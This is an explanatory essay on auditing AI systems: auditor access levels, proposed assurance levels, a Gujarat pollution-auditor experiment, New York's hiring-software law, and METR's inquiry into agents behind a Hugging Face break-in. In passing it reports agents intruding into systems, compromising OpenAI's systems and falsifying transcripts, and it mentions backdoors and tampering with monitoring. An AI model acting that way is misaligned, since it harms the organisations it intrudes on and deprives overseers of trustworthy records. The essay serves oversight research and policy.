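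Some companies have their own reasons to want these proofs. Infobae notes that an intermediary may sell access to one model and secretly supply a cheaper one, which harms both the customer and the developer's reputation. A business that buys AI for sensitive work could require proofs in its contracts. When the people affected by the AI are not its buyers, a regulator would probably have to require the proofs.

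A regulator could begin by requiring commitments, which cost almost nothing. If UnitedHealth had been required to file a dated fingerprint of every version of nH Predict, the filings would not have revealed how the tool worked, but a court's expert who later got access to it could confirm that it was the version that had forecast the patients' care.

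## Giving auditors and evaluators access

A cryptographic proof can show that the lender applied its registered model to the applicant's record, but an auditor still has to decide which facts are worth proving and look for faults that nobody has asked about. Her findings depend on how much the company lets her see, and who hired her may influence what she reports.

### What an auditor can learn from each kind of access

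Proposals for AI audits often leave open what the auditor may see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could check at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | She enters inputs and sees outputs | Whether changing only an applicant's sex changes the decision |
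| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities or a few activations | How close a refused applicant came to approval |
| White-box | The weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain the model | Which small changes to an application move the score most |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Whether the loan records left some people out |

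An auditor can calculate a loan model's error rates for each group without seeing its weights, by running it on past applications and comparing its predictions with repayments. A language model, however, accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor who can only query it has to guess which ones will reveal a fault. Casper and colleagues note that such audits do not reliably find backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) or other failures that ordinary tests miss. A company that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

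An auditor who can only send queries also can't examine the parts of a system separately. Many chatbots come with filters that block certain questions and answers. If a chatbot won't explain how to break into a network, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked the request or the answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model's weights, because the thief gets the model without the filters.

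An auditor who has a model's weights can search for faults more systematically. Suppose she wants to know how strongly each of 1,000 inputs affects one applicant's score. If she can only query the model, she has to change the inputs one at a time, which takes 1,001 runs. If the model is a neural network and she has its weights, she can calculate all 1,000 gradients in about the time of a few runs, and use them to look for small changes that flip the decision. She can also retrain a language model slightly to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally show.

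Neither queries nor weights show how the company built the model. If the lender ran ten tests and published only the best result, the auditor needs the internal records to discover the other nine.

Companies have argued against deeper access. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there are always better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is reasonable for measuring error rates, and auditors can learn little from a neural network's source code without the weights and data. But it is a poor argument against access to the weights, since a model can have both a low error rate and a backdoor.

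Fear of theft is a better objection, but a company has practical ways to reduce the risk. It can let the auditor run any analysis she likes through an interface that prevents her from copying the weights. It can also require her to work in a secure room, under a contract with penalties for leaks.

An auditor who reports finding no problems may have examined the system thoroughly or only typed in questions for a week. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose the access they had and the methods they used.

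### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use such differences in access to propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for developers of the most capable general-purpose systems. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
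| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; incident and decision records; staff in several departments | Problems in areas she didn't sample; undisclosed models |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff, with authority to examine anything | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
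| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In one example, an auditor at AAL-1 reports after three weeks that she found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. She relies on the company's own statements for much of the rest. At AAL-2, she can say that she repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. To confirm this, she has to interview staff as well as read documents, because people may not follow written procedures. Audits at either level are better at finding mistakes and carelessness than fraud.

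Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the best existing practice, AAL-3 at least very difficult, and AAL-4 infeasible. At that time, a company determined to deceive its auditors could probably still have done so.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company instead of one product, including models that only its own staff use. The Hugging Face break-in supports this. The agents were running in one of OpenAI's own tests, and some used an internal model, which an audit limited to released products would have missed. Brundage and colleagues would also have audit findings lapse when the facts behind them change. For example, an audit of the lender's model in March is a poor guide to the version it installs in June.

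The proposal has over forty authors, several of whom work for organisations that test AI models and might benefit if audits became standard, so its treatment of auditors' own incentives deserves a close look. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving to or from a company they audit. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the company pay. But they don't insist that someone else pay until AAL-3, so the company may still pay for audits at the levels that auditors could realistically offer in 2026.

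### Who hires the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on whether this matters comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. An honest audit of a textile plant,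 the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
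3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The other plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Towards the end, the researchers had the engineers repeat readings at a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

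Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they presumably drew less attention than very low ones would have. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to file a false report, a reduction of about 80%.

The same audit firms reported more truthfully when the plant hadn't hired them. Nine firms worked under both systems at once in the first year and 15 in the second, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems. The improvement therefore wasn't just due to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

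The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for readings far above the limit.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the changes depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable to an auditor even when someone checks the readings. If nobody checks, a plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor. An auditor assigned at random still can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover laboratory costs.

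The new system didn't increase participation. In each group, between a quarter and just over a third of plants submitted no audit in a given year, and those plants usually claimed to be exempt.

### What carries over to AI

Proposals for AI auditors include certification, limits on ties between auditor and client, and the threat of losing a licence. Gujarat had versions of these rules, but they didn't prevent widespread false reporting while plants chose and paid their auditors. The rules might have worked better with stricter enforcement, since the regulator had come to regard the reports as useless and gave them only a cursory review. Even so, the experiment is a reason to doubt that such rules are enough by themselves.

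The Gujarat system would suit loan models because there are many lenders and an error rate can be measured as definitely as pollution. A regulator could collect a fee from every lender, assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat a fifth of the audits. An auditor who falsified ten audits would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one repeated. The check could be more exact than in Gujarat, where emissions vary from day to day. If the lender has registered a fingerprint of its model, the second team can run the same model on the same records and should get the same error rate.

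The system would be harder to apply to frontier developers. There are few of them, and few auditors have the skills to examine them, so a random draw might include only three or four candidates. Brundage and colleagues raise the concern that auditors who work for several AI companies could carry secrets from one to another. This would worry a company more if it couldn't choose its auditor. Secure enclaves might help, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried them for joint evaluations only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

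Accuracy is also harder to reward. A second team can rerun the same tests on an agent, but two competent teams may honestly disagree about which tests would show that it is dangerous. An auditor who wants to please the company can therefore choose easy tests without falsifying anything.

In Gujarat, the regulator also had legal limits to enforce and could have a plant's electricity cut off. An accurate audit has less effect where the law sets no limit, as in New York City.

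### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check the software every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must post the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software.

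The main figure in such an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employers and officials conventionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer whose software scored 0.5 would comply with this law by posting the figure, though it might be breaking other laws. The ratio is calculated only from selection rates, so it doesn't show how many of the rejected applicants were well qualified.

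For the study, 155 students acted as job seekers and looked into 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 of the employers and notices about the software from 13.

The study can't establish that about 95% of employers broke the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and the employer decides whether that description fits. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview 35% is covered, but one that gives each of them 40%, and doesn't let the score overrule other conclusions, can use identical software and not be covered.

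An employer with no audit on its website may therefore use no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may have kept its audit private. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. It also prevents unravelling, because a job seeker doesn't know whether a silent employer uses software at all, whereas the lender knew that every vendor had a model to sell and could treat silence as a bad sign.

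Employers also had a reason to keep bad results private. The study puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers suspect that employers posted favourable audits and withheld the others, perhaps on their lawyers' advice. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which is consistent with that suspicion. Suppose 100 employers have audits and half have ratios below 0.8. If employers publish every good result but only one in ten bad ones, 50 of the 55 published audits, or 91%, will show ratios of at least 0.8.

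Even a willing employer may be unable to give its auditor much access. Most employers lease the software from a vendor, and typically neither they nor their auditors can examine its inner workings or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how the auditor gets access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

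Weak enforcement made matters worse. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city department in charge relied on complaints, yet 75% of the comptroller's test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. These are not proven violations, but the gap is too wide to be explained by differences of opinion. The department agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

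Cofone and Strandburg argue that an organisation should not have discretion over what it discloses and when. Local Law 144 gave employers even more discretion by letting them decide whether they had anything to disclose. A simple fix would be to require every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses screening software and, if it posts no audit, why it thinks the law doesn't apply.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

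Outsiders may also need access after something goes wrong. Following the break-in of July 2026, OpenAI brought in Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their access.

The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the raw chain of thought that OpenAI hides from its customers. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit. When the investigators asked how it had compiled the data, and later pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set.

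OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which covered 26 June to 13 July. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI investigated the matter and planned to fix it. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before OpenAI published it, and they did not check its claims.

The evidence also limited the investigation. The data left out a small part of the activity and was still far too much for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also found that the agents under investigation had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts, though only on a small scale.

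METR took no fee, which removes the most obvious motive for a lenient report. It did accept about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments.

OpenAI had considerable control over what the investigators published. They were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It limited them to 30 quotations from the raw chain of thought, although their private report had over 100. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can't check this, though METR would damage its reputation if it were untrue.

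METR also acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that the investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. METR says this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but that it stands by its conclusions. The auditors in Gujarat had a similar problem, since a plant owner who disliked a report could hire someone else next time. An investigator who refuses a fee is still not fully independent if the company decides whether to invite her back.

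### Access by invitation and access by right

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong forum version of the report, blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American air crash, and to control what they publish. If companies won't agree, the reader wanted legislators to consider compelling them to do so after sufficiently severe incidents.

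METR has also argued for more access in future cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. A more thorough inquiry would remove parts of the training data and test whether the behaviour changed. That could help show why a model misbehaved, which transcripts alone may not, but it would require the company to retrain a model.

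Voluntary access for auditors is fragile because a company can withdraw it. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments, and it graded no company above C+. The institute isn't a neutral judge, but a commitment that a company can change on its own is a weak basis for an audit system.

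Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to put pressure on companies. Governments could require audits of the AI systems they buy and require developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. If a company refused an auditor access without good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already may. A separate body would oversee the auditors, like the one the United States set up in 2002 to oversee auditors of company accounts. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

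Purchasing rules and insurance affect only developers that want government contracts, so a law would reach further. It would have to avoid New York's mistake of letting companies decide whether the law applies to them. It could list the events that trigger an investigation, such as an intrusion into another organisation's computers. A public body could choose the investigators and pay them from a levy on the industry. A company that objected to publishing a passage of the investigators' report would have to show the passage to an official who could overrule the objection, much as the GDPR requires when a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret.
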